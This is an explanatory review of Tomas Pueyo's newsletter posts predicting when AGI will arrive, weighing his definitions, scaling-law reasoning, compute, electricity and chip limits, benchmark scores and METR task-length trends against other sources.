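# Tomas Pueyo's Uncharted Territories posts on when AGI will arrive

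## Pueyo's AI posts and what he means by AGI

Tomas Pueyo is a French-Spanish engineer and writer who publishes Uncharted Territories, a newsletter for general readers on technology, geography, history and society. Since March 2023 he has used it to ask how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do. The stage beyond it is superintelligence (ASI), which means AI far more capable than any human at any task. Pueyo uses charts, forecasts and remarks by company leaders to argue that AGI is probably a few years away. Most of this evidence comes from other people, so readers need some care to tell which claims are his own.

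Pueyo mentions in *The Dawn of Magic* (2026) that he has two master's degrees in engineering and once worked as a consultant. The description of an interview on Podbean, a podcast host, calls him an engineer and writer, and Big Think's author page, *Tomas Pueyo*, calls him a tech executive. He reached a very large audience in March 2020 with two essays on the coronavirus. "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now" argued that true infections were far ahead of the official counts and growing exponentially, so each day of delay was harmful. "The Hammer and the Dance" proposed a few weeks of strict measures followed by a longer period of looser control.

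Pueyo reasons in a similar way in the AI posts. He finds a quantity that keeps doubling and projects it a few years ahead. *The Dawn of Magic* applies this method to the whole history of life. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Pueyo lists a series of doublings, each faster than the last. The length of DNA strands doubled about every 400 million years and brain size every 35 million. The number of hominids doubled every 250,000 years, the number of farmers every thousand, and the industrial economy every 20 or so. Transistors have brought a doubling every two years since the 1950s. Each entry measures something different, so the list can't be read as a single curve and extended to predict the next doubling.

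Epidemics also show the limits of the method, because they slow down as they run out of people to infect. A reader of one of the AI posts similarly objected that exponential growth lasts only until it meets an upper bound, and that the companies seem to assume intelligence has none.

### The posts

Pueyo's first post on timing, *How Fast Will AI Automation Arrive?* (2023), came out on 23 March as a paid companion to a free article on the jobs that AI puts at risk. Its free opening, only a few lines long, divides expert opinion into AI experts and "the market", by which he means forecasting sites. It stops partway through a heading that puts the end of the world as we know it about 15 years off. Pueyo uses both kinds of evidence again in later posts.

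In mid-2024 he published "What Would You Do If You Had 8 Years Left to Live?". He later said it explained that forecasters expected AGI by 2032. With the title, he was asking readers to consider what that date would mean for their own lives.

*The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, published in January 2025, is the first post in which Pueyo publicly sets out a full case. He was reacting to news from the previous few weeks. OpenAI had announced o3, which scored much higher on tests than its predecessor, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable rival to OpenAI's earlier o1. Pueyo reviews forecasts, statements from AI labs, test results and possible physical limits, and concludes that AGI will arrive in one to six years, depending on whom one asks.

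He returned to the subject in November 2025 with a run of posts about money. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, he asked whether the spending on AI made sense. On 11 November, in *When Will We Make God?*, he asked why the companies doing the spending expect AGI so soon. This post is free and has the most careful version of his argument. A week later, in *Compute—the Oil of the 21st Century*, which is paywalled after a short opening, he discussed how much compute the investment would buy. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. Pueyo's index of AI posts shows that he finished the month with three articles on consequences, covering AI taking jobs, how to avoid the collapse of society, and what he would do to prepare if he ruled a country.

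*AI in 2026*, published on 24 January 2026, is partly paywalled. In the free part, Pueyo reports falling costs and rising scores, then writes that one AI stands out and "might well be AGI", but the paywall begins before he names it. The index also lists "The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All", dated 30 July 2026, with the subtitle "AGI Dispatch Summer 2026" and no summary. *The Dawn of Magic* followed on 4 December 2026.

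The January 2025 post and *When Will We Make God?* are the posts where Pueyo's full reasoning is free to read. They were published ten months apart, and his account of AGI changed between them.

### Several meanings of AGI

In January 2025, Pueyo described AGI as an AI "capable of doing what most humans can do". In November, he described it in several ways within a few paragraphs.

| When | What the AI must do | Measured against | Physical work |
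|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | What most humans can do | Most people | Not specified |
| November 2025, introducing the companies' view | Nearly all virtual tasks, and do them better | Nearly any human | Excluded |
| November 2025, his working description | Complete a task needing several weeks of hard, independent work | A capable worker | Not specified |
| November 2025, the "most typical" definition | Nearly all tasks that humans can do | People in general | Apparently included |
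| November 2025, his "more practical" definition | Replace AI researchers | Professionals in one field | Excluded |

Pueyo's description of AGI in terms of weeks of work grew out of a complaint about existing systems. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could already answer questions better than most people, he wrote, yet nobody could give one a job, because they didn't grasp context, learn by doing or take initiative, and they made dumb mistakes. On this description, we have AGI once those gaps close. He calls this "quite similar" to the typical definition, which seems generous, since an AI could work alone on software for a month and still be useless at most of what people do for a living.

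Pueyo partly concedes the point with the example of a janitor, whose job would be extremely hard to automate because it involves hundreds of different tasks, many of them physical. He argues that automating an AI researcher might be much easier, quoting Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the long essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner describes a researcher who reads the literature, thinks of an idea, runs an experiment to test it, interprets the result and starts again. All of that happens on a computer, without robots. Pueyo adds that AI researchers know better than anyone how to automate tasks with AI, and that their employers have an extremely strong incentive to automate this job.

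Of the things Pueyo calls AGI, replacing AI researchers comes soonest because it requires automating one occupation instead of nearly all of them, the work is virtual, and the people best placed to automate it already do it. He also thinks it matters most, because an AI that can do AI research can speed up the automation of everything else.

However, a system that replaced every AI researcher might have no general ability, which is what the G in AGI stands for. This bar also may not be much lower than the one about weeks of independent work. Research projects take weeks or months, and an AI that lost track of its work after a day would not replace the people who run them. The main difference between the two bars could be that the researcher one applies to a single field.

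The November wording also overlaps with what Pueyo had earlier called superintelligence. The main text of the January post describes superintelligence as intelligence so far beyond ours that we can't comprehend it. A footnote defines it more plainly as AI that can do any task better than any human, usually meaning cognitive tasks. In November, Pueyo describes AGI as AI that does nearly all virtual tasks better than nearly any human, which differs little from the footnote's definition apart from the two uses of "nearly". His January date for superintelligence and his November date for AGI are therefore forecasts of almost the same thing.

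*AI in 2026* makes the distinction between AGI and superintelligence even less clear. Pueyo writes that reaching AGI depends on getting error rates close to zero, because an AI that almost never errs can chain reasoning steps without end, "effectively becoming a superintelligence". By that reasoning, AGI and superintelligence arrive at about the same time. A few lines later he says that one system might already be AGI, but the free text of the post doesn't make clear which of his definitions he is using.

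The forecasts Pueyo cites use still other definitions of AGI. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions (Pueyo calls it a market, though no money changes hands), has separate questions on a weaker and a more demanding form of AGI. Neither form matches Pueyo's own definition, as he acknowledges. He notes that the weaker one is easier to meet than his. The more demanding one includes robotics, and he believes its forecast date would be much earlier without that requirement.

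### The argument, step by step

*When Will We Make God?* presents itself as an explanation of what the hyperscalers believe. The word is Pueyo's for the companies building the largest AI data centres and models. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI models improve predictably as developers give them more compute, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Pueyo asserts this himself, relying on a graph from a 2020 paper.
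2. If the improvement continues, models will reach the level of a professional AI researcher within a few years. This too is his own claim. He supports it with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models, and with the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete.
3. Companies will then automate AI research, and AI will get better much faster. Pueyo states this in his own voice as well, though the picture of the researcher's job is Aschenbrenner's.
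4. Superintelligence will follow soon after. Here he mostly reports the companies' belief that there is "a straight shot" from AGI to superintelligence, and he leaves the process itself for another article.

The 2020 graph shows models getting predictably better at predicting text they have not seen. Pueyo then makes what he calls a "jump" to the idea that, with enough resources, models will "eventually get there" and be able to do research. The graph does not show when better prediction turns into the ability to do research, so he also needs the benchmarks and task lengths, which come closer to measuring useful work.

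The claim about faster progress has a different gap, because it doesn't account for limited chips. Aschenbrenner's own description of a researcher's job includes running experiments, which require chips, and a company with a million artificial researchers would still have to divide its computers among them. Pueyo comes close to this problem when he asks why AI research wasn't already fully automated, given how much code AI was writing. He quotes a Reddit user who worked much faster with AI but still waited days for colleagues to reply. Pueyo answers that AI managers will also improve and eventually coordinate the work, which would address slow colleagues but not scarce chips.

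Pueyo is more careful about superintelligence in November than in January. He opens the January post by saying that AI looks likely to pass human intelligence within a few years and to become "intelligent like gods soon after". The November post, despite its title, closes with a list of questions for later articles, including whether AGI would lead to superintelligence at all.

Elsewhere in the same post, Pueyo shifts from reporting a view to asserting it. He begins by asking why the hyperscalers think AGI is near, but by the time he reaches their chief executives' statements, he is saying himself that "we're just a few years away from AGI". His closing list of reasons to expect researcher-level AI soon includes the fact that the companies' words and spending are consistent with it. But their belief is what he set out to explain, so it is weak evidence that they are right.

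Pueyo says one could disagree by doubting that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, will keep growing as it has, or by accepting that growth but doubting that it will be enough for AGI. He builds the first doubt into his argument. Following Aschenbrenner, he writes that the present growth in spending cannot last, so AGI will come either in the next few years or dramatically later. His prediction is therefore less definite than the titles imply, since it allows for a wait of decades.

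### Why the date matters to him

The November posts treat AGI's arrival date first as an investment question. If the companies are right about the date, Pueyo argues, there is no AI bubble and the world is investing too little, so readers should double down. If they are wrong, readers could get rich by betting against the companies' shares, or at least avoid losing money when the bubble pops. Pueyo has some personal interest in the answer. In *AI in 2026* he explains why he does not have all his money in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

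Pueyo's concern about work is older and dates to the March 2023 article on jobs. In *Enter the Uncharted Territories of the 21st Century*, which sets out the beliefs behind the newsletter, he predicts that AI will make lives "unrecognizably better" and also push many people into poverty. The earlier AGI arrives, the less time governments and workers have to prepare for that poverty.

Pueyo also discussed whether humanity would survive AI in the comments on the 2024 post. A reader who admired his coronavirus essays complained that he was drifting towards hype, and recommended the AI critic Gary Marcus as a counterweight. Pueyo replied that he had read Marcus closely at first and found him consistently wrong. He wrote that he wanted to believe AI would turn out well, but had found nobody who systematically rebutted the pessimists' case. By his own reasoning, the probability of doom was above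 50%, but he believed the true figure was much lower and acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking.

BlueDot Impact recorded Pueyo's January 2025 post, *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, for the podcast that accompanies its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. In its summary, BlueDot highlights the claim that recent gains in efficiency point to an approaching "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

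## Scaling laws, computing power and physical limits

Pueyo's argument starts from the claim that AI improves predictably as developers give it more resources. He bases this on one of the "most interesting, important, and weird graphs" he has ever seen, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's test loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as they added compute, data and parameters. Pueyo summarizes this as predictions getting "linearly better" with each tenfold increase.

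### The power law behind the graph

The graph does show a straight line, but both of its axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such axes is a power law, and for compute Kaplan and colleagues give it as:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that developers have plenty of data and choose the best model size for their compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommend an exponent of 0.050 for predictions. They also report 0.057, which fits their results before they correct for inefficient training.

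With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Seven tenfold increases multiply it by 10^−0.35, or about 0.45, a cut of 55%. The other exponent would give cuts of 12% and 60%. Each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking. A model that starts with a loss of 6 improves by 0.65 with the first tenfold increase and by 0.33 with the seventh, although the seventh takes a million times as much extra compute. "Linearly better" fairly describes the line on the graph, but it overstates the returns.

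Pueyo also argues that we can predict how the pattern will continue because it has held over seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues were less sure. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but they wrote that it must level off eventually, because no model can guess every next word. They expected their formulas to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Models have kept improving since GPT-4, whose training used roughly 20 times that much compute, based on figures in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026.

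One reason may be that researchers changed how they divided extra compute between model size and data. On Kaplan and colleagues' advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected this after experiments with more than 400 models, concluding that size and data should grow equally, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as much of each. To test the new rule, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as the older Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. The correction also meant that companies would use up the world's text much sooner.

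Lower loss doesn't translate directly into the ability to do research, because loss is an average over every word, and the few words that decide whether a proof is right barely affect it. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and suspected that a smooth decline in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. Later evidence somewhat supports Pueyo. Aschenbrenner points out that OpenAI found predictable improvement on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute. But those results don't show how well a model must score on coding problems before it can do a researcher's job.

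The graph also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining is a shrinking part of how companies improve their models. Since 2024, companies have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now uses most of the compute for training, while pretraining has grown more slowly than before. Companies also let models think for longer before they answer. Both methods can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text.

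### Can transformers solve any problem?

In January 2025 Pueyo asked whether the technology might have a fundamental limit on the problems it can solve, and answered "No". His evidence was a remark by Denny Zhou, who led the reasoning team at Google DeepMind, that he and his colleagues had "mathematically proven that transformers can solve any problem" if allowed to write as many intermediate reasoning tokens as they need. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind LLMs, and tokens are the fragments of words they read and write.

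*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu, Zhou et al., 2024) proves the theorem. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer at once, it can do only a fixed number of calculations one after another. If it writes out its reasoning, it can read each step back and continue from there. The paper proves that a transformer writing *T* steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and any computer calculation of a fixed size can be turned into one, so the theorem covers a wide range of problems.

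Zhou's phrase "any problem" leaves out how large *T* can get. Some problems need circuits so big that no computer could ever write out the steps. A more serious limit is that a network may not learn what it can represent. According to the theorem, some setting of the parameters solves the problem, but the proof gives no reason to think that training would find it.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. Writing out steps helped a lot on the three that need long chains of calculation, such as combining many reorderings of a list. But the team could generate as many examples as it liked, which nobody can do for original research. Pueyo can fairly use the theorem against a sceptic who thinks LLMs can't, in principle, do long reasoning, but it doesn't support his wider conclusion that the technology won't be the limiting factor.

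### Data, money and chips

Having set that worry aside, Pueyo listed five inputs that could still hold AI back: data, compute, electricity, money and the quality of algorithms.

Pueyo conceded the most about data. Companies had already fed their models nearly the whole internet, he wrote, and digitising what remained might only double the supply. A reader of the November 2025 post argued that each improvement on the 2020 graph requires more data, yet the remaining text is of lower quality and AI now writes much of the web. Robots could collect fresh data from the real world, but that would probably take closer to a decade. Pueyo replied, much as he had in January, that developers can use synthetic data, which AI produces, and find better ways to train models, since human experts "don't read the entire internet to develop expertise".

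His first answer has held up well. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep the attempts that reach the right answer and train the next model on them. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data problem. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write more cautiously in *From AGI to ASI* that developers may get past the shortage of data relatively smoothly. By autumn 2026, AI was solving open problems in mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that training on a model's own work is useless. But the method works best where a computer can check the answer. In other fields, 80,000 Hours says only that it works "at least a bit".

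The second answer is weaker, because human brains show that learning from little data is possible but not how developers could achieve it. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still considered the inability to learn from small amounts of data one of AI's biggest weaknesses.

In January 2025, Pueyo was confident that AI would get the money it needed, because he thought everybody knew it was the future and would pay for it. A year later, in *AI in 2026*, he noted that OpenAI would have to raise tens of billions of dollars every year until 2030, and warned that much of the demand for AI was subsidised. The next step up looks affordable. On current trends, a company could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028. 80,000 Hours puts the cost at about $10 billion, at a time when the leading AI companies together take in about $100 billion a year. Another hundredfold increase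 in compute would require trillions of dollars.

Pueyo expected chips to be the tightest limit, and later evidence supports him. He hoped that rivals to Nvidia, such as AMD, Cerebras and Google, would help. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips, so these rivals mostly compete with Nvidia for the same factories. AI already uses around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Once AI uses most of the rest, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours estimates that world chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, the computing power available for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with recent growth of three- to fivefold a year.

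### Electricity

Pueyo was less worried about electricity. He wrote that US data centres would need about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) more by 2028, while solar and wind were adding about 200 TWh every year.

Official figures support the first number better than the second. Berkeley Lab (2025), a US government laboratory, put data centres' consumption at 176 TWh in 2023 and expected it to reach between 325 and 580 TWh by 2028. That is an increase of 149 to 404 TWh, so Pueyo's 200 is towards the low end. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026), wind and large solar plants produced 88 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Rooftop panels and other small-scale solar added about 9 TWh, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and wind account for record 17% of US electricity generation*. Together that is about 97 TWh, less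 than half of Pueyo's second number.

His calculation still holds, because he compared several years of new demand with one year of new supply. Even the top of Berkeley Lab's range implies that demand grows by about 81 TWh a year, less than wind and solar added in 2025.

However, other customers need more electricity too. In January 2026, the EIA (2026) expected total US generation to rise by about 163 TWh between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 81 TWh a year. Data centres at the top of Berkeley Lab's range would use all of that growth, leaving none for new factories, electric cars or other uses. 80,000 Hours calculates that if AI computing grows another tenfold between 2028 and 2030, it would need 40% or more of US electricity. Pueyo also seems to have become more worried about electricity, calling it "arguably a bigger" limit in his reply to the reader who raised data.

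### DeepSeek and better algorithms

Pueyo argued that, despite all these shortages, better algorithms would let AI do more with fewer resources. His main example was DeepSeek's R1, which he said cost 25 times less than o1. He wrote that DeepSeek had "just proved" that models can consume orders of magnitude less money, energy and compute. But he said in a footnote that the true cost was unclear because DeepSeek might be hiding how much compute it used.

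The saving looks more ordinary in hindsight. DeepSeek said it spent $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. Its full costs were much higher. GPT-4's final run, two years before V3's, probably cost about $40 million. Algorithms had been improving about tenfold every two years, so 80,000 Hours would have expected a cost of $4 million. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so it was roughly on trend or a little ahead.

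DeepSeek charged users less than a tenth of what OpenAI did, but much of the difference came from accepting a smaller profit margin, and Google had already released a cheaper model that scored better. R1 was good evidence that a little-known Chinese company had caught up, but anyone who already expected algorithms to improve at the usual rate had no reason to expect AGI sooner because of it.

### How fast compute is growing

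In *AI in 2026*, Pueyo writes that compute has been growing tenfold every two years, or about 3.2 times a year, and must continue to do so. "Compute" can refer to several different quantities, and he doesn't specify which he means in the free part of the post. Genewein and colleagues collect the main estimates for these quantities, partly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The figure for all available compute comes from 80,000 Hours.

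| What is growing | Each year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar of hardware | 1.5 times | about 2 times |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times | about 6 times |
| All compute available to train and run AI | 3 times | 9 times |
| **Pueyo's figure** | **3.2 times** | **10 times** |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 times | 16 times |
| Effective compute, which includes better algorithms | about 10 times | about 100 times |

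Pueyo's figure is closest to the growth of all available compute. It is a little below the growth of compute for the largest training runs and far below the growth of effective compute, the quantity he uses in his argument about AGI. He supports it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which he says cut the cost of running a model tenfold and the cost of training one fourfold compared with the previous generation. Those savings are per unit of work, and the world's total compute also depends on how many chips companies buy.

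### Soon or much later

Pueyo takes his claim that AGI will come either soon or much later from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He illustrates it with a chart by Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting.

Aschenbrenner argues that because we don't know how much effective compute AGI needs, we should spread our uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of over years. He estimates that AI is passing through about five orders of magnitude in four years, whereas Moore's law at its best managed 1 to 1.5 in a decade. He gives three reasons why this must slow down. Companies can hardly spend more than a trillion dollars on one cluster of chips. Designers can switch from general chips to ones built for AI only once. And researchers find the easiest improvements to algorithms first, though he is least certain about this part.

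As an invented example, suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and tenfold every five years after that. AGI would then arrive at the end of 2030 if it needs four tenfold increases, but not until the end of 2040 if it needs six. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to need any whole number of tenfold increases from one to eight should give it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and spread the other 50% over the next twenty years.

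In this example AGI could still arrive in 2035, but it is less likely to arrive in any given year after the slowdown than in a year before it. Pueyo's "either" and "or" are therefore too strong.

The best reply to this argument is that the slowdown will probably be gradual and less severe than a drop to a fifth of the old pace. 80,000 Hours expects that progress that used to take two years might take five to seven, which is about a third as fast. At that rate, the goal six orders of magnitude away would be reached around the end of 2036.

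Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also find delays of years in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. With OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't replace it. If artificial researchers could make up for scarce chips, the delays would be shorter.

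*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of training, argues that AGI could take decades if current methods haven't produced it by about 2030. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so another advance like the one since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. 80,000 Hours expects a similar slowdown. The two sources disagree mostly about how far AI will still be from AGI when growth slows.

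80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including a wait of decades. Pueyo's version of the argument leaves out the second possibility.

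## Benchmarks, task length and the automation of AI research

Extra compute brings AGI closer only if it gives models the skills a researcher needs. Pueyo looks for those skills first in test scores, then in the length of the tasks AI can finish.

### The scores from January 2025

Pueyo reports that o1 scored an IQ of 120 on a Mensa test, which would put it ahead of nine people in ten. The journalist Maxim Lott gave o1 the test using puzzles that anyone can find online. On puzzles that had never been online, o1 scored much closer to the human average, so its training data may have included some of the public ones. An IQ score also means less for a machine than for a person. It helps predict how people will do at work because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. A language model can be excellent at puzzles and still be unable to do a job, as Pueyo complained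 ten months later.

He also cites o1's 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, up from 13% for the previous model. The exam, the AIME, has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, while the olympiad requires full proofs. OpenAI reached 83% by having o1 answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74%, still far above the previous model's score. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad itself.

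The scores for o3 came from OpenAI's announcement in December 2024. The version OpenAI released four months later did worse on all three tests.

| Test | o3 as announced | o3 as released | A later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 88% | 83% | 92% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| FrontierMath | 25% | about 10% | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | 41% to 53% | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |

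GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Pueyo writes that PhDs score 34% on average and 81% in their own speciality, but these figures come from different sets of questions. Rein and colleagues (2023), who built the test, found that experts got 65% of the full set right and skilled people from other fields got 34%. On the smaller "Diamond" set, which OpenAI used to test o3, the figures were 81% and 22%. The researchers had picked the Diamond questions partly because experts answered them correctly, so 81% overstates the experts' accuracy. PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to take the same questions scored about 70%. Even the released o3 scored higher than they did, though experts' own research problems are rarely multiple-choice.

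FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Pueyo gives no human score for it, but quotes the olympiad coach Evan Chen, who said most of the problems looked "well above my paygrade". But about a quarter of the problems were closer to olympiad or undergraduate level, so a score of 25% didn't mean that o3 could do research mathematics. OpenAI had also paid for the test and could see most of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's higher score might reflect more computing power or a different selection of problems.

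In ARC-AGI, the solver works out the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Pueyo's human scores, 75% for the average person and 100% for graduate STEM students, are roughly right for the easier puzzles. LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary people averaged 64% on the harder public set. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced used 172 times as much compute to score 87.5% as to score 76%, and OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later put the cost of the 87.5% run at about $4,500 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro beat that score a year later for about $12 a puzzle. Pueyo is probably referring to this drop when he writes that the cost per task fell 300-fold in a year.

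Pueyo's readers in January 2025 therefore got an overly favourable picture of the product they could soon use. The picture was about a year early, and later models exceeded all three scores.

### Newer tests

In November 2025, Pueyo cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. He noted that the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from about 3% to about 32% in less than a year, and called the race to 100% "inexorable". Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48% in February 2026. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers, so a perfect score may not be possible or even desirable.

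Pueyo reported in January 2026 that the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, had risen from below 20% to 55% in a year, and wrote that AIs had "passed" it. The average person scores about 60%, so that claim was slightly premature. Deep Think scored 85% a few weeks later.

Pueyo was right that hard tests now last months instead of decades. The clearest case is FrontierMath's Tier 4, which contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

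Pueyo's argument is weaker where he turns the scores into a ranking of intelligence. In January 2025, he wrote that the best models had been about as intelligent as rats four years earlier, then dogs, high school students, undergraduates and PhDs, and were now better than PhDs in their own field. "Just project that into the future," he added. The comparisons with students and PhDs follow a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and are based on exams. The comparison with rats isn't based on a shared test. The models of early 2021 were better than rats at some tasks, such as writing a passable essay, and worse at others, such as finding food in an unfamiliar building. Pueyo's ranking also doesn't measure the distance between levels, so it doesn't give a rate of progress to project.

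Pueyo makes a similar leap with programming. OpenAI's head of product had called o3 the 175th best coder in the world, and Pueyo concluded that AI could now "code AI better than most humans themselves". But the ranking comes from programming contests, whose problems are short, fully specified and easy to mark, while an engineer at an AI company works on a huge body of existing code and often has to find out what the problem is.

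### How METR measures task length

Pueyo's better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Each model tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the model's chance of success on the curve is 50%.

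A five-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people. Pueyo is wrong to describe it as "50% mistakes after 5h tasks", because a model that fails half its tasks may get nearly every step right. His five-hour figure was accurate, though. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time.

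Some of Pueyo's readers objected that a 50% success rate is useless and that they would pay attention at 99%. Pueyo replied that progress at 50%, 80% and 90% is "basically the same", because small mistakes accumulate more in longer tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave this idea a mathematical form in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same small chance of fatal error, *k*, in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is then

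*S*(*t*) = exp(−*kt*)

When *S* is 50%, the horizon is 0.693/*k*. At 80% it is 0.223/*k*, about a third as long, and at 99% it is 0.010/*k*, about a seventieth as long. If developers halve *k*, all three horizons double, so Pueyo is right about the rate of progress. The readers who wanted 99% still had a point, because the horizon is much shorter at that success rate.

METR's measurements fit the simple model only roughly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 5.5, while a constant failure rate predicts 3.1. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls more gradually, and the choice of curve matters a lot at high success rates. The last column below is based on a logistic curve through the two GPT-5 figures.

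| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon with a constant failure rate | GPT-5's horizon on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | half a minute |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. It finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. Pueyo's claim holds as long as the whole curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape, even if the failure rate isn't constant.

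But accumulating mistakes can't be the full explanation. GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some attempts. If every task carried the same risk of a mistake per minute, it would have solved nearly all of them some of the time. Some tasks evidently contain something the model can't do, and making fewer random mistakes wouldn't help with those.

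Pueyo also mentions a paper in which a group of AI agents solved, without an error, a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The agents received the rule for choosing each move and voted on the answers, whereas long projects are hard largely because nobody knows the next step in advance. METR wouldn't count the puzzle as a long task, just as it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour work.

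### From 27 hours to three weeks

Pueyo's working description of AGI involves several weeks of independent work, so METR's trend gives a rough date for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Three working weeks are 120 hours, which is 4.4 times as long, or 2.15 doublings. At that pace, models would reach three weeks in just under eight months, around July 2027. Completing the same tasks 80% of the time would take another 1.6 doublings, assuming a constant failure rate, which moves the date to January 2028. Using GPT-5's measured ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons instead gives April 2028. The 99% horizon would reach three weeks between May and December 2029, depending on the curve used to relate success to task length.

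This illustrates how the trend works and shouldn't be read as a forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is only a little over four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

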